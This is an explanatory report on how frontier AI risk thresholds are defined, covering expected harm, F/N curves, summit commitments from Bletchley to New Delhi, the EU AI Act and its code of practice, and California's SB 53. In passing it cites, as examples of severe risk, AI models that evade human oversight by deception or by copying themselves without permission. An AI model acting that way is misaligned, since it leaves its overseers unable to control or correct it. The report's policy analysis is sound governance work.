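# Shared AI safety commitments and the different risk limits behind them

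## What a risk threshold consists of

A risk threshold is a limit on the amount of risk that an organisation or a regulator will accept from an activity. Aviation authorities and nuclear regulators have worked with such limits for decades. The idea is newer in artificial intelligence, where it mainly concerns "frontier" systems, the most capable general-purpose models. These systems might help an attacker build a biological weapon or disable critical infrastructure, or might escape human control. Since 2024 governments and AI companies have promised, in much the same words, to keep severe risks from these systems at an acceptable level and to stop where the risks become intolerable. Many of the companies have also published safety frameworks, which set out how they will assess and limit such risks. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) observe in the *International AI Safety Report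 2026* that these frameworks typically contain no explicit quantitative risk threshold, although aviation and nuclear power use them.

### Risk, expected harm and residual risk

In safety engineering, risk is the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) takes this definition from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to writing safety standards. ISO 31000, the general standard for risk management, instead defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, so it covers opportunities as well as losses. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives priority to the safety definition where human life is at stake.

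Severity is the size of the harm, which analysts may count in deaths, injuries or money. They may also count a dangerous event that comes before the harm, such as a terrorist group obtaining a pathogen. Koessler and colleagues note that the chance of the earlier event is usually easier to estimate, but deciding what chance is too high is harder because nobody yet knows how many deaths would follow. In this literature, likelihood means probability.

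Multiplying the two and adding up over all the possible outcomes gives the expected harm:

expected harm = (probability of outcome 1 × its size) + (probability of outcome 2 × its size) + …

If an activity has a 1 in 100 chance each year of killing 10 people and a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 500, its expected harm is 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 deaths a year. This single figure makes different kinds of activity comparable, but it leaves out how likely and how large each harm is. One certain death every year and a one-in-a-million chance each year of a million deaths have the same expected harm, though few people would regard them as the same risk.

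Engineers also distinguish inherent risk, the level before any safeguards, from residual risk, the level that remains after them. Promises to keep risk acceptable nearly always refer to residual risk. A company can therefore build a model that would be very dangerous without safeguards and still keep its promise, provided the safeguards work as well as the company believes.

### Tolerance, thresholds and red lines

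Risk tolerance is the greatest risk an actor is willing to accept, whether or not the actor has ever stated it. Koessler and colleagues point out that a company accepts some risk whenever it releases a model. In their example, it might accept a 0.01% increase in the risk that someone acquires a biological weapon with the model's instructions. A risk threshold is a limit on estimated risk that pairs a severity with a likelihood. Their template is roughly that the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause X amount of damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. They use "risk tolerance" as another name for the threshold, but the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes the two. The distinction is useful because outsiders can check a company only against a limit it has written down.

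A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which extra safety measures become necessary, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a chemical weapon. Companies rely on capability thresholds because ability is easier to test than risk, but ability is only a proxy for risk. The harm a model does also depends on how many people want to misuse it, how competent they are, and how well society has prepared, so the same model could pose quite different risks in two different years. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and they mildly criticize OpenAI's 2023 framework for calling its capability limits "risk thresholds".

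Putting numbers on severe harm does not by itself set a risk tolerance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of company policies, considers a framework that defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The assessors do not count this as a risk tolerance. The definition helps sort capabilities into tiers but gives no probability.

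"Red line" has two senses. The stricter one is a flat prohibition. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* (2025), an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, defines red lines as specific, non-negotiable bans on certain uses of AI, such as social scoring, and on certain behaviours of AI systems, such as helping to make a bioweapon. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace the idea to arms control and humanitarian law, where the treaties on chemical weapons and landmines prohibit the weapons outright instead of trying to manage their risk. In the looser sense, a red line is a threshold that triggers a large response from developers or governments. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, uses the term this way. Its participants raised the problem that the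 more precisely a line is specified, for example as a score on a particular test, the less closely it tracks the danger that motivated it.

In practice, even a prohibition on AI behaviour depends on probabilities, because no developer can show with certainty that a model will never do something. The OECD-hosted essay calls for developers to demonstrate compliance "with high confidence" and compares them to nuclear operators, who must prove extraordinarily low probabilities of failure. Someone must still decide how much confidence is enough and what probability of failure is acceptable.

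### The chart of frequency against deaths

A threshold that pairs one severity with one probability covers only one size of accident. Regulators who care about accidents of every size draw the limit as a line on a chart known as an F/N diagram or FN-curve. The horizontal axis shows the number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, the yearly frequency of events that kill N *or more* people. Both axes usually go up in powers of ten. Each activity has its own curve, which can only fall or stay level from left to right because every event that kills at least 100 people also kills at least 10. An activity passes if its whole curve stays below the limit line.

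The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, has set a real point on such a chart. Under HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn guide for inspectors of major chemical sites, extends the point into a line with a slope of −1. Ten times the deaths therefore lowers the frequency limit to a tenth, so an accident that kills 500 or more people is intolerable above 1 in 50,000 a year. The Dutch nuclear limit, which Koessler and colleagues describe, falls twice as steeply, so an accident with ten times the deaths must be a hundred times rarer. It permits 10 deaths at 1 in 100,000 a year and 100 deaths at 1 in 10 million.

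The choice of slope is a moral judgement, as the expected number of deaths shows. Adding up F for N = 1, 2, 3 and so on gives the expected number of deaths a year, because an event that kills 30 people adds its frequency to exactly the first 30 terms. For an activity on a line of slope −1, each tenfold range of N (10 to 100, 100 to 1,000) adds about the same number of expected deaths. On the Dutch slope, each range adds about a tenth as many as the range before it. The Dutch limit therefore allows far fewer expected deaths from large accidents than from small ones, which implies that a thousand deaths at once are worse than a thousand separate deaths. In its guidance, HSE cited research that questioned this kind of aversion to large accidents, and preferred to measure risk by the expected number of deaths alone.

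### Five gaps

A complete threshold must specify the size of the harm, its probability, the unit of exposure, the baseline for comparison and the standard of proof. The phrase "acceptably low" does not specify any of these.

A threshold that gives a figure for harm must also state whether the figure covers a single event or a year's total, and which causes count. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a limit could cover only direct effects, which would include harm to a malicious user's victims but exclude harm to workers displaced by AI. They also warn that a twelve-month window would miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. How strict a limit is depends on what it covers. American rocket-launch rules once set separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast, and later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for the three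 combined. The figure in the rule more than tripled, but the total permitted risk rose only from 90 to 100 in a million.

The probability in a threshold can be a number, a range such as 1–5%, or a word such as "likely". Words are the weakest form, and Koessler and colleagues find that regulators very rarely use them in thresholds.

The exposure unit is what the probability is counted over, such as a flight-hour in aviation or a reactor-year in nuclear power. HSE applies its 50-death limit to a "single major industrial activity", which it defines with examples such as all the chemical units that one company controls at one location, or one cross-country pipeline. Without that definition, an operator could divide a dangerous site into ten parts and find each one acceptable. For AI, the unit might be one model, one company, or the whole industry for a year.

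A baseline is what the risk is measured against. Absolute risk is the total risk from an activity, and marginal risk is what a model adds to the risk that would exist without it. Marginal risk depends heavily on the comparison chosen, and Ziosi and colleagues find developers comparing their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models. Even a marginal limit should state the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks, as Koessler and colleagues point out.

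The last part of a risk threshold is the standard of proof, which sets how strong the evidence must be and whether doubt counts for or against the model. Risk estimates for AI are very uncertain, so differences in the standard of proof can matter as much as differences in the other four parts combined. A rule that stops only models that testers have shown to be dangerous will let some dangerous ones through, while a rule that stops every model not shown to be safe will hold back some harmless ones. Regulators can lean towards caution by adding a safety margin, which the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for. Several developers also leaned towards caution in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, applying heightened safeguards because they could not rule out that further testing would show a new model to have crossed a capability threshold.

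### One sentence, two readings

In this hypothetical example, two companies sign the sentence "we keep the risk of severe harm acceptably low" in good faith. The numbers that follow are invented.

| | Reading A | Reading B |
|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | An event that kills 1,000 people | An event that kills 50 people |
| Probability allowed | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Exposure unit | The whole industry, for a year | One model, with ten models a year |
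| Baseline | Unstated | Unstated |
| Standard of proof | Unstated | Unstated |
| Expected deaths a year | 0.1 | 5 |

Under reading A, the expected deaths are 1,000 ÷ 10,000 = 0.1 a year. Under reading B, they are 50 ÷ 100 = 0.5 for each model, or 5 a year for ten models. B's figure is fifty times higher because its probability is a hundred times higher and applies ten times a year, while its event is twenty times smaller (100 × 10 ÷ 20 = 50). The exposure unit, which readers are most likely to skip, accounts for a factor of ten.

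Over twenty years, the chance of at least one such event is about 0.2% under promise A and, if the models' risks are independent of one another, about 87% under promise B.

B is fifty times worse by expected deaths. Someone who shares the Dutch aversion to large accidents would weight each event by the square of its deaths, which makes B only two and a half times worse.

The two unstated rows could shift the result again. If B's signatory counts only the deaths its models add beyond what rival models would have caused anyway, the total that B permits is larger than five, by an amount that can't be determined from the sentence. If A's signatory estimates the yearly risk at 1 in 20,000 but admits that it could be as high as 1 in 2,000, the industry is within the limit of 1 in 10,000 by the best estimate but at five times the limit by the top of the range.

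### Three kinds of disagreement

People who argue about whether an AI risk is acceptable may disagree about how large the risk is, how much risk is acceptable, or what the words mean.

Suppose both companies adopt Reading A in full, with the baseline and the standard of proof filled in, but one puts the yearly chance at 1 in 50,000 and the other at 1 in 500. They disagree about the size of the risk, and better evidence could in principle resolve that. If instead they agree on 1 in 50,000 but one of them thinks this is too high for the benefits, further testing won't resolve the disagreement, because it is about how much risk to accept. HSE draws much the same distinction between how a regulator handles uncertainty and how it weighs economic and political considerations. It handles uncertainty by being open about its methods and assumptions. It calls weighing the economic and political considerations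 more difficult, because success depends on matching the values of society at large.

Disagreement over words is harder to notice because it can look like agreement. The signatories of Readings A and B may estimate every danger identically, and may never have compared their values, because the sentence they share gave them no reason to. The field's vocabulary makes this kind of misunderstanding easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "systemic risk" to mean risk that arises from the way AI changes behaviour, organisations and society, while the EU's AI Act uses it to mean risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. Two officials could agree that systemic risk must stay acceptable and have different dangers in mind.

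The standard of proof involves both facts and values, so it doesn't fit neatly under any one of these headings. The uncertainty of an estimate is a factual matter, but how cautious to be about that uncertainty is a value judgment. Koessler and colleagues list it among the hard normative choices, alongside the value of a human life and the claims of future generations. Two companies can therefore accept the same limit and look at the same test results, yet disagree about whether a model has crossed that limit.

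## What governments and companies agreed at the summits

The common wording on severe AI risk comes mainly from four international summits: Bletchley Park in England (November 2023), Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026). None of the summit texts is legally binding, and only those from Seoul mention thresholds.

### Bletchley

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union, including the United States and China, backed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023). New Zealand joined a year later. The signatories saw a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" in the most capable models and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They agreed to study the risks together and build "respective risk-based policies", while recognising that "our approaches may differ based on national circumstances".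 They did not promise to keep harm below any particular level.

The declaration therefore does not settle any of the five parts of a threshold. The countries acknowledged openly that they might classify and manage the risks differently.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

On 21 May 2024 sixteen AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese company Zhipu, made a much more specific promise. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is an archive copy of the text that the British and South Korean governments announced. Each developer promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, with thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The developer would monitor how close its models came to those thresholds, and would continue developing or deploying a model only if it judged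 that the residual risk would stay below them. If no safeguards could keep the risk below the thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model at all.

No government has promised anything as strict at these summits. But in practice the promise is only as strict as the thresholds, and each company sets its own. Home governments and other "trusted actors" were to give input "as appropriate", and the thresholds had to fit with international agreements that the home government had joined. The companies also had to explain how they had chosen their thresholds and give examples of intolerable situations. The phrase "deemed intolerable" does not specify who decides what is intolerable. The rule on residual risk is clearer because it applies when "they assess" that the risk would stay within the limit, and "they" refers to the companies.

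A footnote allows companies to define thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, deployment contexts or other factors, as long as it is possible to assess whether a model has breached them. If a threshold is a level of risk, safeguards can bring a model back under it. This flexibility causes a problem when the threshold is a capability, because a filter that blocks dangerous requests lowers the risk without changing what the underlying model can do. The residual risk then can't literally be "below the threshold", so the company has to decide separately how much remaining risk is acceptable, even though the threshold was supposed to settle that.

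The provisions on openness also give companies discretion. A company may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. Another clause asks companies to explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part in assessing their models. *New voluntary commitments*, a May 2024 post on the EA Forum, pointed out that this only commits companies to explain whether they involve outsiders, not to involve them. A company that involved none could comply by saying so.

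### What the ministers promised in Seoul

On 22 May, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU agreed to the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (AI Seoul Summit, 2024). The ministers planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify thresholds at which the risk from frontier models "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations", "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. China attended the ministerial meetings but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

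This is a promise to work on something, so a government could keep it by joining the discussions, even if they produced nothing. The British government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, as carried by FE News, was bolder, describing countries as "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* went further, reporting in its headline that the 27 nations and the EU would set "red lines". Readers who relied on the coverage could reasonably have expected agreed limits by February 2025, but the ministers had not promised any.

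The thresholds in the two Seoul texts also differ. The ministers wanted to find the point at which a risk becomes severe, while the companies started from severe risks and promised to find the point at which those become intolerable. If the governments had defined "severe", every company would have had the same starting point for its own limit.

The ministers wrote that severe risks could come from a model that meaningfully helps non-state actors develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons, or from one that can evade human oversight, for example by deception or by copying itself without permission. They did not give a number of casualties or say how to measure whether help is meaningful.

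| Part of a threshold | Company commitments | Ministerial Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | "Severe", with examples left to each company | "Severe", with two kinds of danger as examples |
| Probability | Not stated, and not required | Not stated |
| Exposure unit | One model or system, with no time period | Models or systems, with no time period |
| Baseline | Risk after safeguards; absolute or marginal not stated | Risk before safeguards; absolute or marginal not stated |
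| Standard of proof | The company's own assessment, with no required confidence | Not stated |

The companies came closest to specifying the exposure unit, for which they chose the single model. Sixteen signatories that each release five models a year could therefore keep all eighty below their thresholds while the combined risk grew with every release.

The Seoul Declaration, which ten countries and the EU joined (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources), does not fill these gaps. In it, the national leaders only "note the Frontier AI Safety Commitments" (Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs).

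### What each side delivered

Many of the companies published a safety policy or a similar document. According to *New voluntary commitments*, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had thresholds of any kind when the companies signed. By March 2025, METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had counted nine more safety policies since its first comparison, as well as similar documents from IBM and Samsung. The British government added more developers to its list of signatories on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, and MLex (2025) reported a significant increase in Chinese signatories. The companies did less well on their promise to explain how they chose their thresholds. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, found that companies had set thresholds ad hoc and with limited justification, and that the thresholds differed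 even in which risks they covered.

The governments did not agree on a threshold. The nearest thing in Paris was an expert discussion that the UK government's AI Security Institute and the OECD held during the summit. *Insights from the AI Action Summit*, an account on the OECD's AI policy site, lists participants from Google DeepMind, Meta, the EU AI Office and the nuclear and aviation industries. Some of them argued that frontier AI is too new, has too many uses and has too little accident data for numerical limits like aviation's. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it. The session ended with open questions on roughly the topics for which ministers had hoped to have proposals by then, including how to measure each type of threshold, how to build consensus and what should happen when a model crosses a threshold.

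### What the OECD's respondents wanted

Meanwhile, the OECD had asked for opinions through a public consultation and an expert survey. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of both. In the consultation, which ran from July to October 2024, 45 participants answered open-ended questions. In the expert survey that autumn, 166 of the 379 people invited rated some or all of 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

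The experts agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (an average of 1.56), and almost as strongly that conflicts of interest can affect how people set them (1.54). Of all 98 statements, they most firmly rejected the idea that AI companies alone should set thresholds (−1.43). The Seoul commitments differ somewhat from that arrangement because they call for outside input, but they still leave the final decision with the companies. The experts preferred panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people (1.08).

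Respondents were more divided over numerical thresholds than over institutions. The statement that thresholds should be numbers, or at least ranges of numbers, averaged 0.62, and almost a third of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed, the highest share for any statement. In the public consultation, one participant objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability." The experts also agreed that a lack of reliable methods for estimating risk makes risk thresholds hard to set (1.23). They had no clear preference about how to justify a limit, with expert opinion, limits from other industries and cost-benefit analysis all scoring about 0.6.

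The experts' views on when to stop are the result most relevant to the Seoul promise. Their average rating was exactly zero on whether crossing a *risk* threshold should automatically block deployment. But they agreed, with an average of 0.83, that a company should pause if its model crosses a *capability* threshold and the company can't put adequate safeguards in place. They were more willing to accept a firm rule about capability, which testers can measure, than one about risk, which the rule is meant to control.

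Respondents outside the private sector tended to agree that companies should base capability thresholds on risk thresholds, setting them where a capability would probably bring unacceptable risk. Their average score was 0.70, compared with −0.08 for private-sector respondents. Only about 25 of the respondents who gave their sector were from the private sector, too few to represent the industry, but the difference matters because companies write the thresholds. A company that doesn't base its capability thresholds on risk thresholds never has to state how much risk is acceptable.

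The survey never asked whether thresholds are a good way to govern AI, which limits its use as evidence of support for them. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the questions may have suggested that thresholds are a good approach. Experts raised the issue when they discussed the preliminary results in November 2024. According to the OECD's (2025) meeting summary, participants thought a threshold made sense where risk rises sharply beyond some value, as with a speed limit, but perhaps not elsewhere. Some also wanted to separate the level of risk from the tolerance for it, which neither Seoul text does.

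### Paris and New Delhi

More than fifty countries, including China and India, signed the Paris summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (AI Action Summit, 2025). The United States and the United Kingdom did not (Krishnamurthy, 2025). The signatories praised the earlier summits, noted "the voluntary commitments launched there", and undertook to keep addressing AI's risks to information integrity. The statement does not use the words "severe" or "threshold" and sets no limit on severe risk, so all five gaps remain.

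The *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (Council of the European Union, 2025) records that the European Commission showed drafts of the statement to member states on 14, 21 and 31 January and revised the text after their comments. It also notes that the Paris summit was broader than the first two, with work, culture and public-interest AI on the agenda, which may explain some of the change in emphasis. The record does not show whether anyone proposed or opposed wording on thresholds.

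A year later the New Delhi declaration attracted wider support. *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) reported that 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed it, including the United States, China, the EU and the United Kingdom. The declaration's passage on secure and trusted AI recognises the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and suitable policy frameworks. The declaration does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". A revised draft that EU officials circulated on 10 February, the *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (Council of the European Union, 2026), has the same passage apart from spelling, so the wording was in place more than a week before the summit. The draft does not show who proposed the wording or what it replaced.

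China signed the Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi texts but not the Ministerial Statement, which is the only one of the summits' main government texts that promises work on risk thresholds. Some Chinese developers signed the company commitments and so promised to define intolerable risk, but their government has not joined the promise to help define severe risk.

### The United States and China in late 2026

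After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios (September 2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November, but the two sides' accounts differed, as Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026) described in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

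Both accounts may be accurate reports of one conversation, but they describe different things. Guardrails could be limits on almost anything, including who may buy a model. Human control is a condition that AI systems either meet or fail, and it does not cover the case of a model that faithfully helps a person build a weapon. Neither phrase sets a threshold for the size or probability of harm. These differences are not evidence that either side meant to be vague.

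US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more definite, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (November 2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, noted that this agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Without a text, outsiders can't tell whether "involved" means approving each strike or setting the rules in advance. The summit declarations don't answer this question, because a footnote limits the Paris statement to civil uses of AI, in line with the approach of the earlier summits.

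## Acceptable risk in technical standards and law

The summit texts are not binding, and the limits they leave out are mostly missing from law and its supporting technical standards too. The European Union's AI Act requires the risk that remains in certain systems to be acceptable. A draft European standard then requires the company to write its own criteria for what counts as acceptable. Each document gives more detail than the last about how to decide, but none of them sets the acceptable level of risk.

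### What the international standards leave open

Much of the vocabulary of acceptable risk comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose standards companies usually follow voluntarily. ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Tolerable risk is the level that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society, and the guide treats "acceptable" as a synonym. Under the guide, the designer works out how people will use and misuse a product, identifies the hazards, estimates each risk and decides whether it is tolerable. If a risk is not tolerable, the designer reduces it and repeats the process.

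Guide 51 is written for the committees that draft product standards. For a familiar product, a committee can set specific limits, such as a maximum temperature for a kettle's handle. No committee has set equivalent limits for frontier AI.

Under ISO 31000, each organisation should specify for itself how much risk it may take in view of its objectives. ISO/IEC 23894 applies this approach to AI and lists matters for the organisation to settle. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) reports that these include how to define and measure consequences and likelihood, and how to account for several risks in combination. A company that worked through the list would have specified most of what a risk threshold needs, but it would have chosen every value itself.

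Measuring risk against an organisation's own objectives also works poorly when the risks fall mainly on outsiders. Ziosi and colleagues describe a technique in a companion standard that works out how much risk an organisation can bear without endangering its stability or long-term goals. This makes sense for a bank's loans, but a company could survive an accident that kills people outside it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took a similar approach in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of 2023, which "does not prescribe risk tolerance" and treats tolerance as specific to the context and use. But the framework does state that if a system presents unacceptable risk, for instance because severe harm is already occurring or "catastrophic risks are present", development and deployment should stop until people can manage the risks. Read literally, the second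 example would stop every frontier model, since each carries some small probability of catastrophe, and NIST does not specify how high that probability must be for the rule to apply.

Companies' own safety frameworks define acceptable risk even more loosely than the standards do. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues compared the standards with the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta, and found that the companies' thresholds were only implicitly linked to likelihood and consequences. It was also unclear whether the tiers for different dangers, such as biological weapons and automated AI research, represented the same level of risk.

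### The AI Act's rule for high-risk systems

The AI Act is binding law. It uses "high-risk" for AI systems with certain sensitive uses, such as hiring, and for AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. For these systems, the European Commission's *Article 9* requires a level of residual risk that "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system overall. The requirement doesn't specify who makes this judgment. In practice, the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) judges first, because it has to run the risk management process.

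Providers must also eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". The Commission's original proposal was stricter and required them to reduce risks as far as possible. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, an article from the negotiation period, called this approach unworkable. It favoured amendments that would have introduced considerations of reasonableness, costs and benefits, along with more guidance from regulators. The final wording uses technical feasibility, which limits how far an engineer must reduce a risk but doesn't establish whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

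The Act relies on harmonised standards for such details. European standards bodies write these at the Commission's request, and a company that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. CEN and CENELEC, the two bodies responsible for the AI standards, have drafted one on risk management. The draft, *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptability but "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

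The draft narrows the provider's freedom. It defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, so listing what a system can do would probably not be enough. Providers must take account of the state of the art, which here means generally accepted good practice, not necessarily the latest research. The draft also excludes risks to organisations themselves, so a provider can't base its limits on its own financial resilience. Even so, two makers of nearly identical hiring software could both follow the standard faithfully and set quite different limits.

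### The code of practice for general-purpose models

General-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, fall under a separate part of the Act, which sets extra duties for providers of the most capable models. Providers can voluntarily follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to meet those duties. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter describe the chapter as one way for providers of the most advanced models to comply.

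The code sets a high standard for methods but lets signatories decide how much risk is acceptable. Under the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories will often need to use at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. In Commitment 4, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they commit to specifying acceptance criteria, determining whether a model's risks are acceptable, and deciding on that basis whether to develop, sell or use it.

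The criteria are usually risk tiers. For each kind of danger, the company defines the tiers in advance, mainly by what a model can do. It tests the model, works out which tier the model has reached, and judges whether the risk is acceptable with safeguards in place. The judgement must include a safety margin to allow for problems such as tests that fail to draw out a model's full ability, later improvements to the model, and users who get round the safeguards. The code does not set the size of the margin. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must add safeguards and assess the model again, or hold it back.

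CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, considers it critical that companies define their risk criteria before a model is finished. Companies choose how much risk to accept, but defining the criteria early prevents them from relaxing those criteria at the last minute to suit the model. This protection depends on how definite the criteria are.

The code also requires companies to estimate risks, though not necessarily in numbers. Ziosi and colleagues note that an estimate may be a word such as "moderate", a pairing such as "unlikely" with "high" impact, or a range of probabilities with a range of damage in euros. A company could therefore complete the procedure without writing down a probability. It is slightly odd that the draft standard for hiring software defines risk by probability and severity, while the code for models that might help someone build a weapon relies mostly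 on capability.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for companies that need to comply with the code and with California's law. Its example tier for cyberattacks starts when a model can succeed half the time at hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. METR notes that the code does not prescribe this tier and that the accompanying safeguards may be insufficient. It does not believe that the template reduces risks to acceptable levels. METR also acknowledges that the template may not fully comply, so it can't prove that a company could comply and still take unacceptable risks.

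### Late standards and early enforcement

The European standards are well behind schedule. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, records that the Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023 and that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In October 2025 the bodies decided that an AI standard could skip its formal vote if the consultation went well. They would then leave any comments from the consultation for the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) called this an exceptional and temporary measure.

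By October 2026 one harmonised standard had appeared, on quality management. The draft on risk management was open for comment in Germany until 11 November, according to *AI Risk Management* (2026), a listing by the German standards body DIN. Partly because the standards were late, EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products, so no provider has to satisfy the acceptability rule in Article 9 yet.

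The process has also drawn criticism for its secrecy. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, called for more openness in how the standards bodies work (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

By October 2026 the Commission had not requested a standard for general-purpose models. It instead directs companies to the code, which it presents as comparable to a harmonised standard. But the code carries no presumption of conformity, so a signatory can't assume that the regulator will accept its criteria.

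Enforcement, however, has begun with these models. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of the most capable models.

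According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission pressed OpenAI and Anthropic in November for details of recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response. Such questions could become the first real test of a company's decision that a model's risks are acceptable. If a serious incident follows that decision, the regulator can ask whether the company's risk limit was too loose or its risk estimate was wrong.

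To answer that, the regulator needs its own evidence. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk also summarises, The Future Society and other organisations objected that the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves. They called for the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including companies' test results.

### California's penalty for breaking a promise

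California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe how the developer defines thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, and reviews those safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. The law defines how severe harm must be to count as catastrophic, but it sets no acceptable probability of such harm and no threshold common to all developers.

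Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Violations include failing to publish a framework or comply with it, failing to report a serious safety incident, and making a materially false or misleading statement about the developer's risks. At Seoul, the companies set their own thresholds and promised to respect them. Developers still set their own thresholds under SB 53, but they can be penalized for not following their frameworks.

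As a side effect, the design gives companies that worry about penalties a reason to write vague frameworks. Suppose one company's framework bars the release of any model that scores above 40% on a certain biological weapons test, while another's bars any model whose risks the company finds unacceptable after weighing all the evidence. Both companies build a model that scores 45%, and both release it. The first company has broken its framework and the second probably hasn't, even though the public faces much the same danger from each.

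Companies also have reasons not to write a vague framework. The ban on misleading statements would apply to a company that concealed its real assessment, and customers and journalists can read a vague framework and draw their own conclusions. A company that sets a precise limit can also change it later, either to correct a badly chosen limit or to relax an inconvenient one, provided that it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

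SB 53 also requires the framework to describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards. The main standards let each organisation set its own acceptable level of risk, so this requirement still leaves that decision to the developer.

### OpenAI's compliance document

OpenAI, for example, wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) to meet these requirements. It serves as the company's framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the framework that the EU code requires. OpenAI also keeps its older Preparedness Framework, which includes practices that go beyond what the law requires.

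OpenAI first runs tests that approximate the risk. It decides beforehand what score would suggest that a model has reached a new tier. Some results can help rule this out, but a high score does not establish it, so OpenAI also considers other evidence, such as attempts by human experts to misuse the model. It then makes a "holistic judgment" based on all the available evidence.

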